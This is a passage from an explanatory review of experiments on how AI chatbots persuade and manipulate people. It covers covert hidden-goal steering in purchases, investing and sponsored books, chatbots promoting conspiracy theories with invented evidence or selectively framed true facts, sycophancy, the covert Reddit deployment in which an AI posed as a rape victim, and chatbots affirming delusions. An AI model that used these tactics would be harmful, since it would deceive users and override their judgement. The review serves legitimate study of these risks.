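In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who rated the political issues a second time, usually about ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared for both the AI and the canvassers.

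### Where the advantage comes from

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that had to write replies about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 percentage points, plus or minus about 1.7.

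When the AI was limited to the same space and time as the coached debaters, it was as persuasive as they were, which is impressive but not superhuman. This tie suggests that the AI wasn't unusually good at choosing words. The limits mainly reduced how much information it gave. Checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well understood they felt.

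The limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so we can't tell from the tie which mattered most. But the *Levers* experiments also point to the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 pp, while an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6 pp, or 27% more. Focusing on facts and evidence was also more effective than storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, or deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with an estimated gain of 0.3 pp.

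The gain per claim probably shrinks as the number of claims grows. At 0.3 percentage points each, the 25 claims that the slowed AI left out would have added 7.5 points, but slowing it down reduced its effect by only 4.2 points. This comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues.

It's also unclear why more claims should be more persuasive. Each claim may strengthen the case a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. Or people may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves. The first two are forms of rational persuasion, at least if the claims are true. The third is much closer to bypassing a person's judgement. The data don't show which explanation is correct.

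Speed and length might also leave people less opportunity to object. Studies by Tomaino found that people argue back less against an AI, which could let weak arguments pass unchallenged. Opinions adopted without much thought tend not to last, so if this were the main reason for the AI's advantage, its effects should arguably have faded faster than the humans'. But in the ten-month follow-up, the AI kept at least as large a share of its original effect as the humans did.

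Chen and colleagues' results cast doubt on the idea that more facts generally make a chatbot more persuasive. They used the same information instruction as the *Levers* team and found no overall benefit. In their second experiment, GPT-5 raised support for its side by 20.4 pp with a plain instruction to persuade, but by only 11.0 pp with the information instruction. An older GPT model showed a similar drop, while Claude and Grok did slightly better with the information instruction. When Chen and colleagues had another model rate the conversations, citing named sources and numbers had almost no association with changes of opinion. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association. The causation could run the other way, since a chatbot may be more likely to suggest an action to someone who already seems to agree. But the drop in GPT-5's effect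 came from randomly assigned instructions, and the number of facts alone does not explain it.

### More claims, more errors

If information changes people's minds, its accuracy matters. In the *Levers* experiments, an AI with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed fairly closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

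The most persuasive settings produced less accurate claims. With the information instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. In the 500 conversations picked for maximum persuasion, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. Several of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, whose summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts and add weaker ones.

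On this explanation, the errors are a side effect of making more claims and don't themselves persuade anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model to make up information. The model became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. Comparing all the conditions gives stronger support. Those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims.

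People do not seem to react badly to false claims either. In the expert study, people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

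In the election experiments, the models were explicitly instructed to be truthful. Nature Asia reports that in all three countries, models that argued for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. Developers therefore can't assume that telling a persuasive chatbot not to lie will make it accurate, or equally accurate for both sides. If a company learned that rewarding a chatbot for changing minds reliably produced more false claims, and kept doing it, it would be hard to regard those claims as honest mistakes.

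### Why some studies find less

Not all studies have found that conversation makes AI more persuasive. In two studies on controversial political issues in the US, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*) found that neither messages the AI customised for the individual nor interactive messages meant to make people think the issue through were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

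The findings on customising conflict little with the *Levers* experiments, where tailoring added less than half a percentage point on average. The findings on conversation do differ, and one likely reason is sample size. *Levers* describes the earlier work as smaller in scale, and an advantage of about 3 percentage points is easy to miss without thousands of participants. "Not clearly more persuasive" is also a weaker claim than "equally persuasive". The purpose of the conversation may matter too. Argyle and colleagues used interaction to get people to reflect, while the most effective *Levers* conversations gave them facts. The *Levers* models did worse when they concentrated on drawing people out than when they were simply told to persuade, so the two teams may disagree less than their summaries suggest.

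Studies comparing AI with human persuaders have also produced mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between the two (Hedges' g = 0.02). Hedges' g divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of individual scores, which lets researchers combine studies that used different scales. If opinions had a spread of 25 points, a g of 0.02 would be a difference of half a point.

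The studies behind that average differ greatly, and much of their evidence isn't about conversation. The seven studies made 12 comparisons, and in seven of these the AI wrote only a single message. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were old by the time the search for studies ended in May 2025. Two measured how effective people thought a message was, which is closer to approval than to a change of belief. The people the AI was compared with were not world champion debaters either, so exceptionally skilled opponents can't explain why it failed to win.

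If the AI's advantage comes mostly from how much it can say, AI and humans should be roughly equally persuasive in short single messages. But short messages can't fully explain the parity in the meta-analysis, because some of its AI models did hold conversations. In the two largest of those comparisons, a Claude model and human campaign messages did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. When Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with newer models, the chatbots were clearly more persuasive. Improvements in the models probably account for part of the change.

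People's view of the chatbot also affects how persuasive it is. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's economic misconceptions in three replies, and it was less persuasive when a warning led them to see it as politically biased. Most persuasion experiments include no such warning, but in an election campaign the chatbot's opponents would have good reason to give one.

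## Experiments in which AI deceives or covertly steers people

In most persuasion experiments, the AI argues openly for one side. Some researchers have instead tested systems that hide their aim or make up evidence, which would count as manipulation under most definitions. The earliest of these experiments used no language.

### Steering choices without words

The nearest thing to a literal test of "hacking" human decisions used simple games. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) asked whether a program could learn from data how people choose, then use that knowledge to push their choices towards a target.

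The researchers first recorded people playing a game under ordinary conditions and trained a small neural network to predict each player's next move. This network served as a simulated player. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, which they called the adversary, against the simulated player. The adversary controlled what the player saw or won, and its reward depended on whether the player did what the researchers wanted. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many for live volunteers, so real people faced the adversary only after it was trained.

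In the first game, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and each choice produced either a smiley face worth one cent or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it couldn't give its target square more rewards than the other. People still chose the target square 70% of the time.

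The adversary did this by assigning the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose it. Suppose the left square is the target. A player who has just won there several times will probably choose it again and miss a reward on the right, so the adversary puts one there. Both squares end up with 25 rewards, but the player has seen far more of the left square's. If the player switches to the right, the adversary briefly rewards the left more often.

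In the second game, people saw 350 shapes. They had to press a key for the common shape but not for the rare one, and the adversary chose the order to cause mistakes. In the third game, players could invest up to 20 units with a partner in each of ten rounds. The investment tripled, and the partner decided how much to return. An adversary playing the partner learned to repay generously at first and then cut its repayments, returning nothing in the last round.

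| Game | People used to build the simulated player | People who faced the adversary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Target chosen 70% of the time; 50% would be an even split |
| Holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 in random order |
| Investing | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more than a partner repaying at random |

A few hundred people's choices were therefore enough to build a useful model for each game, because the adversary could do the rest of its training against the simulated player. That player had to be modeled on human choices, though. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm on the simulated human player, it got its target only 58% of the time.

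These results support the idea that data can reveal exploitable regularities in human choices. They are much weaker evidence about conversation, because players had at most a handful of possible moves and the adversary controlled nearly everything they could learn about the game. The researchers did not measure suspicion, but players in the first game could hardly have noticed rewards that never appeared on the screen. The method can also serve other ends, since a version of the investing adversary trained to equalise the two players' earnings narrowed the gap between them.

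### Advice with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested covert steering through conversation. Their 233 participants each considered three invented situations. Some involved purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others involved emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, one harmful option was a suspiciously cheap product with few or no reviews, available only by pre-order. Participants rated the options before and after talking to GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

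The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the chatbot. A neutral version had instructions to help the user. A manipulative version had secret instructions to steer the user towards a particular harmful option. Its prompt offered 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 if they chose another harmful one and none if they chose the good one. These points existed only in the prompt, and nobody retrained the model. The third version had the same secret aim and a list of manipulation techniques from the psychological literature.

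People moved to a harmful purchase in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative chatbot and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, which would reduce the gap from 33 points to about 27.) For emotional problems, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. These counts include people who switched from one harmful option to another, not only those who gave up a good one.

The list of techniques did not increase harmful choices, but it may have made the manipulation easier to spot. In their comments on the purchases, 13.2% of participants who had the manipulative chatbot without the list mentioned an ulterior motive without being asked about one, as did 28.9% of those whose chatbot had the list. For emotional problems, fewer than 10% did so with either version. More people may have had suspicions that they didn't write down. Most people called the manipulative chatbots helpful,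 about 76% to 86% depending on the version and the topic, compared with 87% to 98% for the neutral one. A company that looked only at approval would have seen a small difference between the chatbots, even though the effect on decisions was large.

People may follow advice more readily when the purchase is imaginary. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people invest experimental money that converted into real pay. They first decided how much to invest in each of six rounds, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value. The other charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 50 units a round, the funds compare as follows, before the same market growth applies to both:

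$$(50-2)\times 0.91 = 43.68 \qquad (50-6)\times 0.97 = 42.68$$

The first fund is better here whatever the market does, and the second is always better for investments of 67 units or more. Every investor therefore had a right answer, whatever their attitude to risk.

Without advice, about 64% of investors chose the better fund. When a chatbot had secret instructions to promote the better fund, 87% chose it, but only 34% chose it when the secret instructions were to promote the worse one. The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model. Human lay advisers who earned a commission for selling the worse fund were less effective, as 49% of their clients chose the better one.

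Greubel and colleagues also told investors that the chatbot came from their bank, and that the person playing the bank would earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose. This made no detectable difference. But the researchers did not say which fund earned the bonus, so investors knew about the conflict of interest but not which recommendation to distrust. The worse fund also cost the investor in the example only about 2% of the final value, and people might do the arithmetic themselves if a mistake would cost them a month's rent.

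### Promoting sponsored books

Shopping is a likely place for covert steering because sellers already pay for prominence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent eBook readers each picked a book to receive from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

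The researchers tried five ways of promoting these books, then asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| Method of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
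| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself. The large increase came from instructing the model to persuade, and its size did not differ significantly among the five models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 22.3% of the people who used the persuading chatbot without labels said they had noticed any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured.

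The chatbot told to persuade subtly was harder to detect, but it sold a third fewer sponsored books than the one that persuaded freely. A company that wanted to keep its steering secret would therefore have a smaller effect on customers, though still a much larger one than search placement does.

Labels helped people identify the sponsored books but did not clearly make them less likely to choose one. The share who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels. That drop could be chance, but the groups were small, so the data also fit a real reduction of about 12 points. As in the election experiments, much of the effect remained when people knew about the attempt to persuade them.

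It is less clear that the buyers were worse off. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. Participants could also swap their book for a dollar, and those who had used a persuading chatbot kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had used a persuading chatbot. These participants lost some control over how they chose, but perhaps little else. A real shop would sponsor whatever earned it the most, which could leave its customers worse off than the participants were.

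### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Harmful changes are easier to identify when the beliefs are factual. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. They allowed the chatbot to lie in every study except the third.

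In the first study, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points on a 0 to 100 scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. In the second study, the ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. OpenAI's safeguards at the time evidently did little to prevent this use. One participant's confidence that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

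Large changes in belief were more common when the chatbot argued for the truth, a difference the averages don't show. In the first study, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The chatbot more often persuaded people that a theory had some truth to it than that it was certainly true.

People did not seem to see through the false arguments. In the first two studies, they rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as having stronger arguments than the one that refuted it, and as no more biased. The difference in argument ratings may not be general. When Costello and colleagues pooled all four studies and counted only conversations in which the chatbot had followed its instructions, people rated the chatbot that argued against the theory more highly overall.

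In the third study, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, the share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points. When it argued against one, it still lowered belief by 11 points. The rise shrank partly because, in 15% of conversations, the model was told to promote the theory but did not. It often argued against the theory instead, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points.

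When the model did promote the theory, it kept 64% of the effect it had without the accuracy instruction. It mostly used true statements, picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so checking each claim would not catch this kind of deception. The instruction also protects people only if the operator includes it, and someone trying to spread a conspiracy theory would leave it out.

Immediate correction worked well. After the first study, people had another conversation in which they learned that the chatbot had misled them and saw its false claims refuted. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. The participant who had reached 99% ended the second study at 10%. Outside an experiment, however, there may be nobody who knows that a correction is needed.

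The fourth study used newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. Claude had the largest estimated effect of the three but the lowest share of false claims, at 41%, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. GPT-5.2 mostly refused the task or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points among people who talked to it. Safeguards against this use are therefore possible in a capable model, but three of the four developers had not built effective ones.

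The researchers also asked people to write a mock social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theories, the share of people willing to post in favour of them fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theories, that share rose by less than 9 points, and each of those increases could have been due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. If so, changes in belief would overstate how far a false idea would spread.

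### Manipulative attempts and their results

All of these studies measure what happened to people. A developer could instead count how often a model tries to manipulate, which needs only transcripts. Akbulut and colleagues measured both for Gemini 3 Pro, in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The conversations were about public policy, finance or health. Some people talked to a model instructed to pursue a hidden goal using particular manipulative cues. Others talked to a model that had the hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive or invent anything. A third group read information cards. Afterwards, the researchers asked about people's beliefs and gave them a chance to commit to an action and to put money behind it.

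The model could behave manipulatively when asked, and it changed what people believed and did. The results differed by topic and country, so a test on British voters, for example, would be a poor guide to how the model would affect Indian patients.

The model's use of manipulative cues (its propensity) did not reliably predict how far people moved (its efficacy), possibly for several reasons. One chatbot might only annoy people by guilt-tripping them in every reply, while another might make a sale with a single false claim about a price. People may also recognise a familiar tactic, as some of Sabour and colleagues' participants apparently did. The honest parts of a conversation can also change people's beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues' political chatbots were most persuasive when instructed to give facts, which would produce large effects and perhaps few manipulative cues. A low count of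 cues therefore doesn't show that a model is harmless.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI classify these risks differently. In September 2025, DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for handling severe risks from its most capable models. The threshold for this risk covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. DeepMind's framework report on Gemini 3 Pro included earlier results from the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

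OpenAI moved in the other direction. Its Preparedness Framework, which plays a similar role, originally tracked persuasion as a main risk category, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The difference matters less for everyday commercial steering, because a chatbot that sells sponsored books would fall far short of severe harm under either approach.

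### Steering without instructions

In every conversation experiment so far, somebody told the model what to achieve. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) included a group who talked to a model that nobody had given a goal. They asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Most then had a spoken conversation of about ten minutes with GPT-4o, while a control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

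Some people interacted with a model that was instructed to hold one of the two positions, though not to persuade anyone of it. Compared with the control group, the model assigned the position that feminism had not gone far enough moved people 0.96 points in that direction. The model assigned the opposite position moved people 0.38 points towards "too far". The model with no assigned position also moved people, by 0.37 points towards "not far enough". This last effect is small, equivalent to about 4 points on a 0 to 100 scale, but was unlikely to be due to chance.

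GPT-4o seems to have had a leaning that made it better at arguing for one side. When it had to argue that feminism had gone too far, it gave evidence less often and changed the subject more. But good arguments for that position may be harder to find, and some people may have shifted towards the answer they thought more respectable. The experiment covered one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

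Sycophancy did not explain the changes of opinion. Frantzi and colleagues used another AI model to check the transcripts for sycophancy, which it found in 98% of the conversations with no assigned position and 87% of the others. People in the sycophantic conversations felt that the model agreed with them more and found it more persuasive, but, as in other cases where approval did not match change of belief, their opinions did not move further. This comparison is not a strong test, because only about one conversation in ten lacked sycophancy and the researchers did not assign sycophancy at random.

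Slanted summaries can also affect what people buy. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries tended to present the product more positively, although nobody was trying to sell it.

These cases involve influence without a hidden goal, and many definitions of manipulation would exclude them. A model that leans the same way in every conversation also differs from one that has learned to do whatever earns it a good rating, which would require training on people's reactions. But an unintended slant can arise without a bad actor, and it reaches everyone who asks about the subject. GPT-5.2's behaviour in the conspiracy study shows that such a tendency can even override instructions, in that case to people's benefit.

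## Whether persuasion in experiments carries over to ordinary life

Researchers paid most of the people in these experiments to spend several minutes reading and answering a chatbot's messages. In ordinary life, someone can delete a campaign's text message unread, or use a chatbot for years without mentioning politics. How much AI changes public opinion therefore depends on how many persuasive conversations people have, as well as the effect of each one.

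### From one conversation to a population

Before a chatbot can affect an election, somebody has to reach voters and hold their attention long enough for a conversation. The conversation has to change what they believe. The new belief then has to last, survive the other side's arguments and lead to a vote. If each step keeps only a fraction of the people from the step before, the number of votes changed is roughly

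$$V = N \times h \times b \times l \times s \times a$$

Here $N$ is the number of people reached, $h$ is the share who have a conversation, and $b$ is the share whose opinion the conversation changes. Of those changes, $l$ is the share that last, $s$ is the share that survive counter-argument, and $a$ is the share that lead to action.

Chen and colleagues measured the early steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). They ran ads on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw an ad, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. In a separate survey experiment, a conversation raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points at first, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later. The table applies these results to 130 million people, about half of all American adults.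 The last two fractions in the table are invented.

| Step | Share remaining | People |
|---|---|---|
| See the ad | | 130,000,000 |
| Have a conversation | 0.88% | 1,150,000 |
| Change their opinion | 13% | 149,000 |
| Still hold the new opinion after five weeks | 38% | 57,000 |
| Keep it after hearing the other side | 50% | 29,000 |
| Vote accordingly | 50% | 14,000 |

An effect of 13 percentage points among people who talked to the chatbot works out to about 0.01 points among everyone who saw the ad. The true effect could be even lower, because people recruited through Meta seemed, from the transcripts, harder to engage or persuade than the paid survey participants.

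*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A campaign would therefore usually gain more from reaching a larger audience than from using a more persuasive chatbot.

Chatbots may still be a cheap way to win votes among the people they reach. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for online video ads. But they assumed that chatbots would have their full experimental effect in the real world, while video ads would have only 1% of theirs. The median expert they surveyed expected 14% for video ads, which would cut the ads' cost per vote to about $7.

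People argue back less against an AI, so counter-argument may be a weaker obstacle during the conversation than afterwards, when a friend or a rival campaign can argue with them and the AI isn't there to answer. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, attributes the reduced pushback to a belief that an AI's position is fixed. In the experiments, on questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some people that they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI were persuaded more.

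### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a company with a popular chatbot could shift its users' political views by secretly changing the chatbot's instructions. They built a working chatbot service and gave 3,160 registered voters from three US states four weeks to get used to it.

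For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group had a version that argued against each member's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the subject could come up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The others had an unmodified version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end of the eight weeks.

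That single conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers), about ten times as much as the eight weeks of covert persuasion, which moved them by 0.034. Support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month changed by 21 percentage points with the conversation and 1 point with covert persuasion. The margin of error on the smaller figure ran from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect might have been zero. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of covert persuasion was building up.

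The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. A chatbot would have even fewer chances to raise many other issues. Only 0.04% of conversations concerned abortion, for example.

The rarity of persuasive conversations doesn't fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimated that people who did have one moved by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert conversations were a much weaker treatment, with a median of 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The effect may also have faded quickly, since it was larger among people who had raised a relevant subject in the last 24 hours, though the researchers did not assign that timing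 at random.

The chatbot could persuade people even when its aim was hidden. Earlier in the study, the researchers paid the participants to discuss social media with it. Some used a version secretly instructed to present social media favourably, and others used a balanced version. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later.

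People with the covertly persuasive version were also somewhat more likely to think it biased and less willing to recommend it, but they used it about as much as the others did. The researchers then generated replies to the same opening messages using instructions to persuade openly. A reward model trained to predict people's preferences scored these replies lower than the covert ones. Training on approval might therefore discourage a chatbot from arguing openly about a subject the user didn't raise, without discouraging subtler influence.

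The experiment may have overstated ordinary exposure, because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. But it probably fell short of what a determined company could do, because the instructions were deliberately restrained and nobody had trained the models on changes of opinion. Even a true effect of 1 percentage point could matter in a close election.

### The case that persuasion has not appeared at scale

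If campaigns and governments had superhuman persuasion technology, its effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for them in the 2026 US midterm elections and in foreign influence operations, and concludes that AI's success at persuading people in experiments has not carried over to ordinary life.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet lost badly. Polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas Republicans should have done better than their polls if the ads had produced a late swing that polls partly missed. This is good evidence against a huge effect. It can't rule out a small one, because Republicans might have done slightly worse without the ads, and a change of a tenth of a point would be undetectable in polls that miss by four.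 The ads were also one-way messages, so this isn't a test of the kind of conversation that worked best in experiments.

Some campaigns also used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. Javaid (2026) reports in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that developers taught these bots to sound like the candidate. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes one such campaign, run by Ace Parsi, a Democrat in heavily Republican West Virginia. Parsi called himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel listened to.

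According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded to its chatbot, and that 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is about 2 to 3 people per 1,000 targeted. These figures measure only attention. To learn whether the messages changed votes, a campaign would have to randomly withhold them from some voters and compare the two groups.

Influence operations, in which a government or other group secretly tries to sway public opinion, seem to have done even worse. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, with links to countries such as Russia, China and Iran. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, and several used ChatGPT to fake engagement by writing replies to their own posts. But OpenAI published the report in 2024, when models were weaker. It could also include only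 the operations it had caught, and more successful ones might have been better hidden.

Tadepalli thinks the experiments make persuasion easy because participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their beliefs strongly, and tend to trust the AI by default. Simon also stresses that getting people's attention is difficult, and thinks changing a view they already hold is even harder. The same obstacles would limit useful persuasion, such as encouraging people to quit smoking.

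In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) estimates with moderate uncertainty that AI's overall persuasive ability is between that of a median human and that of a median professional, such as a salesperson or diplomat. Direct experiments suggest a higher level, but Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of effects outside experiments. Part of the difference between the experimental results and the estimate comes from Linch's broad definition of persuasion, which includes building relationships, directing attention and starting movements. A ten-minute conversation about a policy doesn't test these abilities.

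Linch also discusses a case in which AI did better outside a controlled test. Contractors' ratings for OpenAI put GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of a human comparison group. Researchers in Zurich then secretly posted GPT-4o's arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. The AI's accounts seem to have changed minds at about the 98th percentile of real users. The two percentiles measure different things, so the difference may mean little. The AI also lied about who it was, posing in one case as a rape victim. Getting attention was not a problem on the forum, since its users had asked for arguments, but the case shows that covert AI persuasion can work on unpaid people when they are already listening.

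### Why real effects could be easy to miss

Tadepalli's evidence is much better at ruling out large swings than small ones, and some uses of AI are too new for there to be much evidence either way. People also increasingly ask chatbots for advice, and when they do, they are already paying attention.

So far, few people openly ask Claude for advice on how to vote. In a sample of 250,000 US conversations with Claude from a week in September, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026).

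Political conversations became much more common as the vote approached. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood. In judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests, they were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding. A slanted chatbot might have the most influence in these contests, because voters know little about them and hear few opposing arguments. Anthropic's figures don't show whether the answers changed any votes.

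### Getting people to act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that people often act without first changing their minds, which contradicts an assumption of the chain described earlier. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, AI models urged some of them to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament, while a control group discussed a neutral topic. Signing meant visiting a separate website and giving a name and email address. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

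In the second experiment, different instructions worked best for changing attitudes and for getting signatures. Instructions to give information about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Instructions that combined several strategies increased it the most, by 23.7 points. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An AI can therefore get supporters to act without changing anyone's opinion, an effect the earlier calculation would leave out.

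The lack of a correlation between the two effects is less certain than their size, because one experiment compared only 15 conditions and the other 8, too few to rule out a moderate link. Although the petitions were real, the researchers again paid people to have the conversation, and signing took very little effort. As with the small donations in the canvasser experiment, the results show that AI can cause an action once somebody is listening, but not how many people would listen or whether AI could get them to do something that takes much effort or money.

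### False beliefs after long conversations

Population averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. In 2025 and 2026, journalists and doctors described users whose delusions began or worsened during long conversations with chatbots. These people had already given the chatbot their attention, often over thousands of messages.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people whose logs showed signs of delusion. An AI model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and showed signs of sycophancy in more than 80%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

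In the chat logs Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots affirmed false beliefs, but the logs don't show that the chatbots created those beliefs. Conversations tended to last much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship. The researchers note that romantic messages and claims of sentience could promote heavy use or result from it. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, so the logs don't show how common such harm is.

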